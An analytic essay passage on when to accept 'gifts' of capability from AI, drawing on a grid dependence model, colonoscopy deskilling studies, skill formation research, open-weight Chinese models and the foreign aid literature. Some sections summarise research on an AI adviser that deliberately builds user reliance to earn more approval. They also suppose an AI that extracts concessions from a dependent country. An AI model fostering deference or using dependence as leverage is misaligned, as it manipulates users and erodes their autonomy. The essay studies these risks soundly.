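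It would also matter less if people stopped working. Mead's claim that recipients owe work in return assumes that other people have to work to support them. If machines grow the food, someone who doesn't work is not living off his neighbours. Mead's other argument, that some people live badly without an enforced routine, would still apply. The American trial provides some evidence about this, although most recipients still had jobs. Their gain in happiness faded after the first year, leaving them about as happy as the comparison group.

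An AI might know exactly who would cope badly with the income, and require only those people to do some work. This would be more accurate than Mead's rules, which apply to everybody, but the AI would have to watch each person closely. It would be better to offer the routine of work to anyone who wanted it. On the evidence so far, a country has little reason to refuse the income for fear that people would spend it badly, and better reason to refuse an offer that came with such close monitoring.

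### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to have. It states that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it should provide this while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

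Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. They consider excessive caution harmful. They also admit that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

The rule works well for the mathematician who wants to rely on AI less. The AI could ask whether they would like only hints from now on. If they agree, it can hold back the full proof without being paternalistic.

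If the AI doesn't ask, it has to guess what the person would endorse, and even a correct guess isn't consent. A doctor who operates without asking lacks the patient's consent, even if the patient would have agreed. *Internal and external paternalism* allows that a paternalist may aim only at what someone's "true or ideal self" would want. So an AI that gives people only what it thinks they would endorse can still be paternalistic, although it at least has to aim at their own values.

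The rule is harder to apply when the help has changed what the person wants. Suppose a man writes to his daughter every week, slowly and not very well, but he likes the letters to be his own. He asks an AI to check his spelling, and later to improve a few sentences. After three years the AI writes the letters, and he glances at them before they go. The prospect would have appalled him at the start. Now he thinks it over carefully and says, perhaps just as sincerely, that he is content, because his daughter hears from him more often and he no longer sees the point of struggling.

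If only the earlier answer counts, the rule forbids too much. For example, a woman who thought opera was boring, but came to love it because a friend kept taking her, would not have endorsed the change in advance. Relying only on the later answer is also a problem, because the giver may have produced that answer, just as it may have produced the implant user's gratitude.

It helps to ask how the change came about. Askell and colleagues suggest testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. The AI could show the man his old letters, explain how its share of the writing grew, and see whether he minds. This would catch an AI that had deliberately worn down his wish to write. It would be less useful if the change was accidental, because the AI would have nothing to hide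 and the man might not mind only because he had stopped caring. As with the implant, he would probably learn more from a month without the help.

A superintelligence could perhaps predict what he would conclude after a year of careful thought, but his conclusion might depend on where he started. If he began by rereading his old letters, he might decide to write his own again, and if he began with his daughter's replies, he might decide to leave the writing to the AI. An AI that chose his starting point could therefore choose what he endorsed.

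Like Gandhi with the pills, he should set a limit before he starts. He might tell the AI that it can correct his spelling but not write his sentences, and that it should ask him again every January. He could still change his mind, but he would know that he had. If the AI won't keep to a rule like this, he has a good reason to turn down its help with the letters. That reason doesn't apply to the dementia pill, which he would have wanted three years ago and still wants.

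## Dependence: being worse off if the giver stops

After three years of leaving his letters to an AI, the man in the last example may also have become worse at writing them. If the AI stopped, he might send no letters at all instead of going back to writing them slowly himself. So a gift can leave people worse off when it ends than they were before it, even if it did them nothing but good while it lasted.

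Suppose a country's electricity grid delivers 100 units a day under human operators and 160 under an AI system, which wastes less power and finds faults sooner. As long as the operators stay in practice, the country relies on the AI but doesn't depend on it, because if the AI stopped, they would take over and the grid would deliver 100 again. If the operators leave and nobody replaces them, the grid would deliver only 70 when the AI stopped, because the people running it would have to learn on the job. The country now depends on the AI, since losing it would leave the country with 30 units a day less than if it had never accepted the system.

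Losing the gift would set the recipient back 60 units while the operators are there and 90 once they have gone. Losing any useful gift is a setback, but dependence begins when the setback is larger than what the gift added.

The case for refusing such gifts goes as follows:

1. Some gifts leave people worse off, if they stop, than if they had never accepted.
2. The recipient can't make sure that the gift will continue.
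3. The possibility of stopping gives the giver influence even while the gift continues.
4. So people should sometimes refuse a gift, or accept it only in a form they could afford to lose.

The first two premises are weaker than they look. Compared with refusing, the country gains 60 units for every day the AI runs and loses 30 for every day after it stops. If training new operators takes ten years, five years of service make up for the loss. Refusing would mean going without those 60 units a day, some of which would have heated homes. But this calculation assumes that the country can get by on 70 units a day. If its hospitals and water pumps need 80, people will die when the AI stops, however much extra power they had in earlier years. So whether the country would fall below what its people need matters more than whether it would be worse off.

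Most patients taking the dementia pill would rely on it without becoming dependent, because if the supply stopped, their disease would start to progress again, as it would have done years earlier without the pill. The formula is also public, so the giver can't stop the supply. The memory implant creates dependence if natural memory doesn't come back, and the AI administration creates it once the officials have forgotten how to do the work.

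### The power to stop

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over its trading partners because it can interrupt the trade, even if it never does so or threatens to. Its influence depends on how much the partner would lose and how long and painful the adjustment would be. One of his examples was Nazi Germany, which by 1938 accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany often paid more than the world price for crops from the region, which was good for the farmers but meant they couldn't find another buyer on the same terms.

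A free gift is a more extreme case. Nobody else offers the same terms, and the giver may lose nothing at all by stopping.

Suppose that the AI running the grid, or a new government that directs it, starts asking for some of the electricity. The country does better to agree to any demand smaller than its exit cost. It would give up at most 60 units if its operators were still in practice, but as many as 90 if they were not. If the giver asks for 75 of the 160 units, a country without practiced operators agrees, because the 85 it keeps is more than the 70 it would have without the AI. But it had 100 before it accepted the gift, so it is now worse off than if it had refused, even though the AI never stopped running the grid.

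The giver could also ask for a military base or a change in the law, and it could ask again the next year. The loss the country would suffer if the giver stopped therefore weakens it in every later bargain, including those unrelated to electricity. If the two sides always split the difference, the giver would get 45 units a day from a country without operators and 30 from one with them. So the operators are worth 15 units a day to the country even if they never touch the controls.

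Hirschman later found his argument too simple. In a 1978 essay, he observed that a small country usually thinks much harder about escaping its dependence than the large country thinks about preserving it, because the large country has other concerns. This difference in attention helped some small countries become less dependent. It would help much less against an AI that can run millions of copies, because such an AI could give each recipient its full attention.

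None of this happens if the giver never makes demands. A country that trusts the giver's intentions and whoever will direct the giver in thirty years can ignore the third premise, though it would still have to worry about accidents.

### An adviser that gains from being followed

The country in the example could have decided to keep its operators, but people can also come to depend on an AI without deciding to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, so nothing happens unless a person acts on it. How often she ignores the advice can change, so always being free to ignore it may not keep her safe.

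In the model, ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes like this:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades with disuse, and η(mₜ) is how strongly the adviser's latest message increases it. A flattering message might have a high η, and a plain answer might have an η of zero. The last factor is 1 − εₜ because someone who already follows most of the advice has less room to follow more.

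Suppose she follows 40% of the advice, δ is 0.05, and the adviser sends a message with an η of 0.10. Fading reduces the 40% to 38%, and the message adds 0.10 × 60%, or 6 percentage points, so she now follows 44%. After a plain answer, she would have followed 38%. If the adviser keeps sending messages with this η, the share she follows, ε, settles at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%.

Oberman then asks when an adviser would do this on purpose. In the model, the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and a user who already defers to it gives more approval for the same answer. The adviser can therefore give up some approval now to build reliance and get more approval later. In one example, reliance doesn't fade, and a reliance-building message immediately loses the adviser 0.10 of approval because it is slightly less useful. The message raises ε from 0 to 0.10, which adds 0.10 of approval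 in every later round.

Whether the message is worth sending depends on how much the adviser values later rounds. If it values each round at 55% of the one before, the extra approval is worth 0.10 × (0.55 + 0.55² + ...), or about 0.122, which is more than the message cost. A second message raises ε to 0.19 and is worth 0.110. A third would be worth 0.099, slightly less than its cost, so the adviser goes back to plain answers. If it valued each round at 45% of the one before, even the first message would be worth only 0.082, and the adviser would never send it. At 99%, it would keep sending messages until she followed about 99% of its advice.

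The length of the relationship matters for the same reason. If messages build reliance ten times more slowly and the adviser values each round at 95% of the last, the adviser does best never to build reliance in a 15-round session, but building it becomes worthwhile in a 16-round session. A company could therefore remove the incentive by wiping the adviser's memory often enough. It could also cap the share of behaviour that follows the advice, which limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, an adviser that forgets its users is less helpful to them.

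Oberman calls the update rule a caricature, and the model leaves out how good advice often helps someone form a better plan of her own. The result also depends on the assumption that users who defer approve more. Without that assumption, the adviser gains nothing by building reliance.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that assumption. It looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or take over decisions that should express the user's own values. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average where users described acting on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often with regret. The study also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict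 which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor reliably discouraged risky replies. So an AI trained on approval may have some incentive to encourage deference, but this evidence doesn't show that the incentive is strong.

Sharma and colleagues also rated how much people needed the AI, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. At the mild end, users checked with Claude out of habit. At the severe end, which was rare but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, they said they couldn't get through the day without it, and some asked whether they should shower or eat first. Even the severe cases may not show dependence. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, and some of these people may have coped just as badly before they had Claude. The team saw each conversation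 on its own, so it couldn't compare the same person before and after they started using Claude.

Oberman's model doesn't settle this either, because it holds fixed what a person can do alone. In the model, if the adviser vanished, she would go back to her old behaviour, however high ε had risen. She relies on the adviser, but she becomes dependent only if her own ability has faded in the meantime. Oberman notes that this can happen even when the adviser has no incentive for it, and that wiping the adviser's memory would not restore her skills.

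### Doctors who lose their assistant

The most direct evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. Without the software, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

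*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
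|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but after the team adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors seemed to have neither gained nor lost skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small change. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found no decline in unassisted detection.

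Even with the AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. This is odd because trials usually find that such software raises detection. The doctors may have got worse so quickly that the software couldn't make up for it, but the centres also got busier. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Budzyń's team adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the Norwegian study is better evidence because it was planned in advance and followed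 the same doctors through all three phases.

Overall, experienced doctors probably don't lose much skill within a few months. Nobody has yet measured what happens after ten years.

### People who never learn

The grid's operators still knew how to do their jobs when they left, but nobody replaced them. So AI's effect on people who are still learning may matter more than its effect on experts. If a beginner never learns a skill she would have learned without the AI, she depends on the AI even though she hasn't lost any skill she had.

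Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, and was not significantly faster. (Anthropic, which supported the study, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.)

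Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write all their code finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65%. Two others who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a year later.

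Other experiments have found conflicting effects of AI on learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle test in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People also asked for help more often when it was cheaper, which is a reason for concern about free help. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI in a study session learned about a quarter more than those who couldn't, and were still ahead a week later.

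The evidence over longer periods is only indirect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except among users who had reached elite contests. The site doesn't record AI use, so the researchers had to infer it from how people practised. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. AI companies can see how millions of people use the skills they already have, but not whether anyone is gaining new ones. Experiments can measure that, but only for small groups. A country deciding whether to let an AI run its grid would therefore have to guess how many competent operators it would have in twenty years.

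### Free Chinese models in American firms

Several Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of their AI models, the numbers a computer needs to run them, for free. American companies, including Airbnb, are already accepting this gift of capability.

A firm that has downloaded the weights can keep running the model on its own machines whatever the Chinese company does, which makes this gift very different from the AI on the grid. If the company stopped publishing new weights, the firm's model would work as well as before but slowly fall behind those of its competitors. The firm would have time to switch to another model, perhaps an American one. Switching would mostly involve customising and testing the replacement, and the firm would have had to do much of that work anyway if it had chosen another supplier at the start. By that measure, most of these firms rely on the Chinese models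 without depending on them.

Some firms could still be in trouble. A small company might have a product that makes money only because the model is free, and no engineers who could adapt another one. A firm that had built a model into many of its products would also face a real cost if it had to remove the model quickly, for example because someone had found a backdoor in it. Congress could force the same hurried removal by banning the model, so these firms' own government may be the party most able to cut off their access. A rule that applied only to new projects would cost them much less than an order to remove what they already use.

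Hirschman's argument applies better to the whole country than to any single firm. If thousands of firms counted on the next Chinese model, Beijing could gain some influence by threatening to withhold it, even though no single firm would suffer much. More open models from American companies would reduce that influence without taking anything away from the firms.

### Everyone depends on someone

One objection is that all specialisation creates dependence. Adam Smith described ten workers who made 48,000 pins a day by dividing the work, and doubted that any of them could have made 20 alone. Most people in cities can't grow food, and if the farms failed they would be far worse off than their ancestors, who could grow their own. If dependence were reason enough to refuse a gift, people should have refused nearly everything that made them rich.

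Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about skills. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has not lost any power that matters. GPS is itself a capability gift, which the United States provides free to the whole world. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

Ordinary dependence is usually bearable because the supplier also needs the customer, and the customer has alternatives. A baker needs customers as much as they need bread, and if the baker closes, most of them can go to another baker, eat what is in the cupboard or learn to bake from someone who knows how. These protections might not exist with a superintelligence. It might not need its recipients at all, so they would have to secure other suppliers, reserves and skills themselves.

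Competing suppliers are the most familiar protection. Europe, Russia and China run their own navigation satellites, and most phones can use several systems, so losing GPS would now be a nuisance for most people. Competition also weakens the giver's bargaining position. An AI that demanded 75 units from the grid would lose the job to one that asked for five. If each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, all three will stop in the same year only once in a thousand years. But the causes may well be related, since three AI systems might run on the same kind of chip or answer to the same government. If a shared fault stops all of them in one year out of fifty, adding a fourth supplier with the same fault would not reduce that risk. Competing suppliers also do not bring back the human operators.

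A two-year stockpile of a drug is enough if another factory can start making it within two years. Nobody can store two years of electricity or tax administration, but a country could keep a copy of the AI on its own machines, as the American firms do with their Chinese models. The copy would grow out of date and carry any hidden faults of the original, but it would still be much better than 70 units a day.

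The third protection is to maintain the old skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. The lessons take only a few hours. For the grid, suppose human operators take over for one week a year. The country loses 60 units a day during that week, or about 1.2 a day averaged over the year. In return, it has 100 units a day instead of 70 whenever the AI is down. The gain exceeds the loss if the AI is down more than about 4% of the time. The practice is worthwhile for much rarer failures if 70 units would leave hospitals without power. Training on simulators would reduce the lost output.

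It is unclear how much practice is enough to preserve a skill. The Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after they began using it. If their skills did decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. Keeping experts in practice also doesn't train beginners, who need years of real work. A country that accepted the AI administration could leave one region in ten to human officials, and change the region every few years so that the same citizens didn't always wait longer for permits. It would then always have some officials who had done the whole job, and a place to train their successors.

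## What foreign aid shows about help from the powerful

Some governments already let outsiders pay for much of their work and do a good deal of it. In 1999, aid to Malawi equaled 89% of its government's spending, and aid to Rwanda equaled 99%. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack 2004) lists 27 African countries where the figure was at least 25%. Many of these countries had received large amounts of aid for a decade or more, so there is a long record of what happens to states that accept help from much richer ones.

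Researchers usually count both grants and cheap loans as aid, so recipients have to pay some of it back. Bräutigam and Knack call a government aid-dependent if it can't do many of its basic jobs without foreign money and expertise. By that standard, a country can be aid-dependent even if losing the aid would only return it to where it was before the aid began.

### How aid could weaken a government

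The best-known worry about aid is that it lets governments avoid bargaining with taxpayers. In Europe, this bargaining probably helped to make rulers accountable. If foreigners provide the money instead, rulers can ignore their citizens, as they can in some oil-rich countries. Citizens may not even know how much money there is. Bräutigam and Knack report that donors were paying for over 30% of Tanzania's government spending in the mid-1990s, but that 70% of donor money did not appear in the 1996–97 budget. Aid can also shrink the tax base directly, because foreign aid workers rarely pay local income tax. At one point the Tanzanian government's whole wage bill was $100 million, while donors were paying untaxed advisers $200 million.

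Donors also hire away the officials a government most needs. One project in Kenya hired seven economists from the civil service by offering them $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. The project presumably got good economists, but the government lost them, and their former colleagues had a new reason to feel underpaid.

Officials who stay may have little time for their own work, because every project brings meetings, reports and inspections. Some senior officials in Ghana spent as much as 44 weeks a year on visits from donors. In another country, a donor study recommended cutting the number of projects from 800 to 300 or 400, but three years later there were 2,000. Donors often bypass overloaded ministries by setting up their own offices, as most did in Mali, but then the ministries never learn to run the projects. A World Bank study found that ministries in Zambia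 became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy.

Unstable aid also discourages long-term investment. A ministry that doesn't know whether money will arrive next year is unlikely to start a road that takes five years to build. Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, cite research that volatile aid shifts government spending from investment to day-to-day expenses, and that unpredictable aid is associated with more corruption.

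But aid can also strengthen a government. In 1990 Burundi had one qualified accountant in its entire public sector, and donors can pay to train more. Donors can also press rulers to answer to their own people. *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa* (Goldsmith, 2001) describes how donors demanded that Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, allow other parties after he made the country a one-party state in 1982. In July 1997 the International Monetary Fund suspended its loans to Kenya. Soon afterwards Moi repealed laws that controlled public meetings and announced electoral reforms, although diplomats suspected he would abandon the reforms once he was receiving money again.

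### What the statistics show

Since aid could help or harm, researchers have compared countries to see which effect is larger. Bräutigam and Knack found that aid made African governments work worse. *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) found that it made countries less democratic. Goldsmith found a small link in the other direction, and so did Jones and Tarp, who reviewed earlier work and made new estimates with more recent data.

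| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bräutigam and Knack | 32 African countries, 1982–97 | 18-point score for corruption, bureaucracy and the rule of law | 1 point lower if aid is higher by 12% of national income |
| Djankov and colleagues | 108 countries, 1960–99 | 10-point democracy index | 0.6 to 1 point lower over five years, for a country that gets more aid than three-quarters of the sample |
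| Goldsmith | Most African countries, 1975–97 | Seven-point index of political freedom | 0.4 points higher five years after aid rises by 10% of national income |
| Jones and Tarp | 104 countries, 1983–2010 | Average of five measures, including democracy and judicial independence | About 2% of a standard deviation higher, in the next four-year period, for each extra 1% of national income |

Most of these effects are small. The average country in Bräutigam and Knack's sample received aid worth 14% of its national income. They estimate that this lowered its score by just over one point out of 18. Goldsmith calculates that the median African country would need aid worth more than 90% of its national income to move into the "free" category.

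Djankov and colleagues describe aid as a bigger curse than oil. They estimate that oil lowers the democracy index by only 0.02 points in a country with more oil revenue than three-quarters of the sample, but even that country may not have much oil, since most of the sample has little or none. Their long-run estimates make a fairer comparison. In these, a country that began with an average level of democracy loses all of it if it receives aid worth 1.9% of national income or oil revenue worth 12.2%. By these estimates, aid is about six times as harmful per dollar. It is hard to believe that so little aid could end democracy in a country. Bolivia, one of their examples of a heavily aided country, had been electing its governments since 1982.

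Bräutigam and Knack's result is also less solid than it looks. In their simplest comparison, the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard. When aid was measured relative to national income, its effect was significant under a method designed for ranked scores, and again when they corrected for how donors choose recipients, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on the method. They also found that each extra dollar of aid went with about 34 cents less tax. This estimate uses 24 countries, including Sudan, where taxes are recorded as falling from 81% of national income to 6.8%. The 81% is almost certainly an error, and one error could matter a lot in such a small sample. Ghana, one of the most heavily aided countries in Africa, had the largest rise in tax revenue and shared the largest rise in the governance score.

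The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Bräutigam and Knack looked at how well officials do their jobs. Data on bureaucracy and corruption were patchy, so Jones and Tarp looked mainly at the rules that constrain rulers. Aid could improve elections while damaging the civil service.

That doesn't explain why Djankov and colleagues disagree with Goldsmith, since both measured democracy. The Cold War may be part of the reason. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) argues that donors' threats to stop aid unless a government reformed were less credible during the Cold War, when donors had geopolitical reasons to keep paying. Jones and Tarp found a more robust positive link after the mid-1990s. *Foreign Aid Allocation Tactics and Democratic Change in Africa* (Dietrich and Wright) found that economic aid made African countries more likely to adopt multiparty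 politics between 1989 and 2008. But Djankov and colleagues say their negative result also holds for 1989–99 alone, so the Cold War can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of aid seems to matter too. In Jones and Tarp's estimates, most of the benefit came from steady aid meant to improve government, which made up only about a tenth of all aid. Aid for things like industry, farming and banks had no clear effect on political institutions, and some estimates were negative.

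### Did the aid come first?

Suppose a civil war ruins a country's courts, and donors respond by sending food. Someone who simply compared that country with peaceful ones would wrongly conclude that the food had damaged the courts. The opposite error can occur when donors reward governments that have already reformed, because aid then appears to have caused the earlier improvements.

Nobody can assign aid to countries at random, so researchers look for factors that affect how much aid a country gets but have nothing to do with how well it is governed. One such factor is population. Small countries get more aid relative to their income, probably because donors like to have a presence everywhere. If small countries are also worse governed, aid might be the cause, but so might other effects of being small, such as having fewer trained people to choose officials from. Another common choice is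 the former colonial ruler. France gives more aid to its old colonies, but it also left them its laws and style of administration. Jones and Tarp doubt that anyone can find a fully convincing factor of this kind, and they don't claim that their own result proves aid helps.

In *Precolonial Centralization, Foreign Aid and Modern State Capacity in Africa*, Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson looked for a cause older than the aid. They measured precolonial centralization as the share of a country's people whose ethnic groups had at least two levels of authority above the local community before colonial rule, as large kingdoms did. Countries with more precolonial centralization received less aid, and their bureaucracies improved more after the mid-1990s. So aid could look harmful just because more of it went to countries where building a state had always been harder.

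Between 1984 and 2014, a country that received 10% more of its national income in aid ended up about 0.55 points lower on a four-point scale of bureaucratic quality. When Broich and colleagues accounted for the older history, the gap shrank to about 0.3 points. In their other versions of the comparison, it shrank by 31% to 40%. Accounting for that history removed almost none of aid's apparent harm for 1984–95 but most of it for 1996–2014 in nearly every version, and what remained in the later period could easily have been chance. Broich and colleagues think that colonial institutions at first hid the influence of the older ones, then faded. This is plausible but hard to test with 36 countries.

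Aid might also have opposite effects in different countries. *The Amplification Effect*, a study of 124 countries between 1960 and 2009, found that aid strengthens a country's existing political institutions, making democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. If this is right, the average effect could be close to zero even though aid has a large effect in each country. Aid would also be most likely to entrench a bad government in the countries that most need help.

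This evidence gives a poor country little reason to refuse all aid for fear that it would harm the government. Even Bräutigam and Knack, who are among the pessimists, think many African countries should get more aid, provided that donors choose recipients more carefully and deliver it better.

### Countries that outgrew aid

American aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the years after the Korean War, and in 2010 South Korea joined the main international committee of donor countries. Taiwan received American economic aid throughout the 1950s and stopped needing it in the 1960s. When Botswana became independent in 1966, Britain was covering about half of its government's running costs.

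Botswana became less dependent on aid while still receiving a lot of it. According to Goldsmith, aid came to more than 10% of its national income in the late 1970s and less than that in the 1990s. The share fell mostly because the country had become so much richer. In the 1990s it was still getting about $83 in aid per person a year, nearly three times the African average.

Goldsmith notes that Mauritius, which is often grouped with these countries, never had much aid relative to its income. It grew by exporting sugar and then clothes. It is more useful as an example of how a small country can do well without much aid.

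Bräutigam and Knack give the credit to governments that had a clear plan and used aid to improve their civil service and central institutions. Botswana's government decided what to build and then looked for donors to pay for it. It also kept foreign officials in their posts until local people had trained to replace them. *The effects of rejecting aid on recipients' reputations* (Carnegie and Dolan, 2020) notes that Botswana stopped accepting much of the aid it was offered in the 1970s.

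These countries had other advantages. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence and already had a tradition of centralised chiefdoms, which fits Broich and colleagues' argument. South Korea and Taiwan could sell their exports to the United States, which wanted them as allies. Both were also dictatorships until the late 1980s, so their success shows that a country can become rich on aid, but not that aid makes rulers answer to their people. Drawing lessons from a few countries remembered for their success is also risky, because other governments had plans too and are rarely written about.

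### The American cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid. It then cancelled most programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and closed the agency that summer. USAID had been the world's largest humanitarian donor, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). Its recipients had little time to prepare, whereas Taiwan had about a year's notice before the United States ended its economic aid in 1965.

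UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* describes the best-known projection of the consequences, more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The Center for Global Development's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* covers a different period. It estimates 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives lost from the fall in money spent, and 670,000 to 1,600,000 from the fall in money the government committed.

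These death figures are estimates, which researchers usually make by estimating how many deaths each dollar prevented in the past and multiplying by the dollars lost. The result will be too high if governments, other donors or patients find replacements for the aid. Nigeria's parliament, for example, added about $200 million to the health budget within weeks of the freeze. The result will be too low if a sudden stop does more damage than the loss of money alone would, for instance because drugs sit in a warehouse after the drivers have lost their jobs.

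The evidence from actual deaths is much thinner. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died after the funding stopped, and whose parents say the loss of medical services played a role. These cases are evidence against Marco Rubio and Elon Musk's claim that no deaths have been linked to the cuts, but they are too few to estimate a total. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* points out that representative data from humanitarian crises don't exist. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?* (July 2026) concludes that the number is lower than academics imagine but higher than Musk will admit. A more precise answer will probably have to wait for new mortality surveys.

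For the most part, these deaths are evidence of how much good the aid was doing rather than a reason to refuse it. Suppose donors supply a country with HIV drugs that keep 50,000 people alive, and stop after 20 years. If the country could never have bought the drugs itself, those people would have died much sooner without the aid. Refusing would have been better only if the country would otherwise have built its own health service, and that service would have saved more people over the whole period. This may be true in some places, but the death toll alone can't establish it.

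The US aid cuts show that a donor can stop giving for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient. An African health minister could have met every American condition and still lost the money because of a US election. A country that accepts an AI-run health service from a foreign company faces the same risk, and it should ask for a notice period and a stock of drugs before it closes its own clinics.

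### Governments that refuse

The tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 10,000 people in India. The Indian government turned down most of the help that foreign governments offered, and sent its own ships and medical teams to Sri Lanka. In 2011 it tried to end British aid, partly because of what one official called "negative publicity of Indian poverty". It gave way after Britain pressed it to keep accepting the aid.

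Refusals like these are common. Carnegie and Dolan found that governments rejected aid in 32 of 66 natural disasters that each killed more than 300 people between 2004 and 2012. *Rejecting the gift horse* (2010), which covers refusals of disaster aid from 1982 to 2006, found that poorer states refuse less often but that need alone doesn't explain who refuses.

Carnegie and Dolan argue that refusing aid makes a government look capable. In their model, outsiders can't tell whether a government is competent. A competent government gains little from foreign help, which brings red tape and supplies that spoil in port, so it refuses. An incompetent one may refuse too, to look competent, but it then loses the help and has to hide how badly it is coping. This bluff is worth trying only if outsiders might believe it, so a middle-income country is more likely to try it than a very poor one.

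Their evidence broadly fits the model. In a survey experiment, learning that a country had refused disaster aid could improve people's opinion of its international standing. Countries with more resources and stronger armed forces also refused aid more often, even when they needed it. This is worrying because a government can improve its reputation by refusing help, while disaster survivors go without it.

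Reputation doesn't explain every refusal. In May 2008 a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people in Burma, and the military government held up foreign aid for weeks. Hardly anyone would have believed it could manage alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a think tank, observed that disasters had led to major political changes in countries such as Indonesia, and that Burma's rulers might see foreign help as a threat. The rulers may have been right about the danger to themselves, but that was no good reason to refuse aid on behalf of the victims.

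Eritrea is the most interesting case for the argument that governments answer to the people whose taxes fund them. Bräutigam and Knack name its president, Isaias Afwerki, as one of the few African leaders who would say no to donors, at least until war broke out with Ethiopia in 1998. If the argument is right, Eritrea's government should have become unusually accountable. Instead, it has never held a national election and has kept many of its citizens in military service for years. Rulers who do without foreign money can bargain with their people for resources, but they can also take those resources by force. One country can't refute the theory, but Eritrea shows that refusing aid doesn't guarantee better government.

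### How gifts from AI would differ

Much of the harm that critics of aid describe comes from donors' clumsiness, and a superintelligence could avoid a lot of it. It could write its own reports, fit its work into the government's plan, and do without hiring away a ministry's economists. It could also get help past corrupt officials. Djankov and colleagues cite a survey which found that Ugandan schools received on average only 13% of the grants meant for them between 1991 and 1995. An AI could pay each school directly and check that the money had arrived. More of its gifts could also be solutions, which do less to corrupt a government than money does because a president can't steal something like a drug formula that anyone can read.

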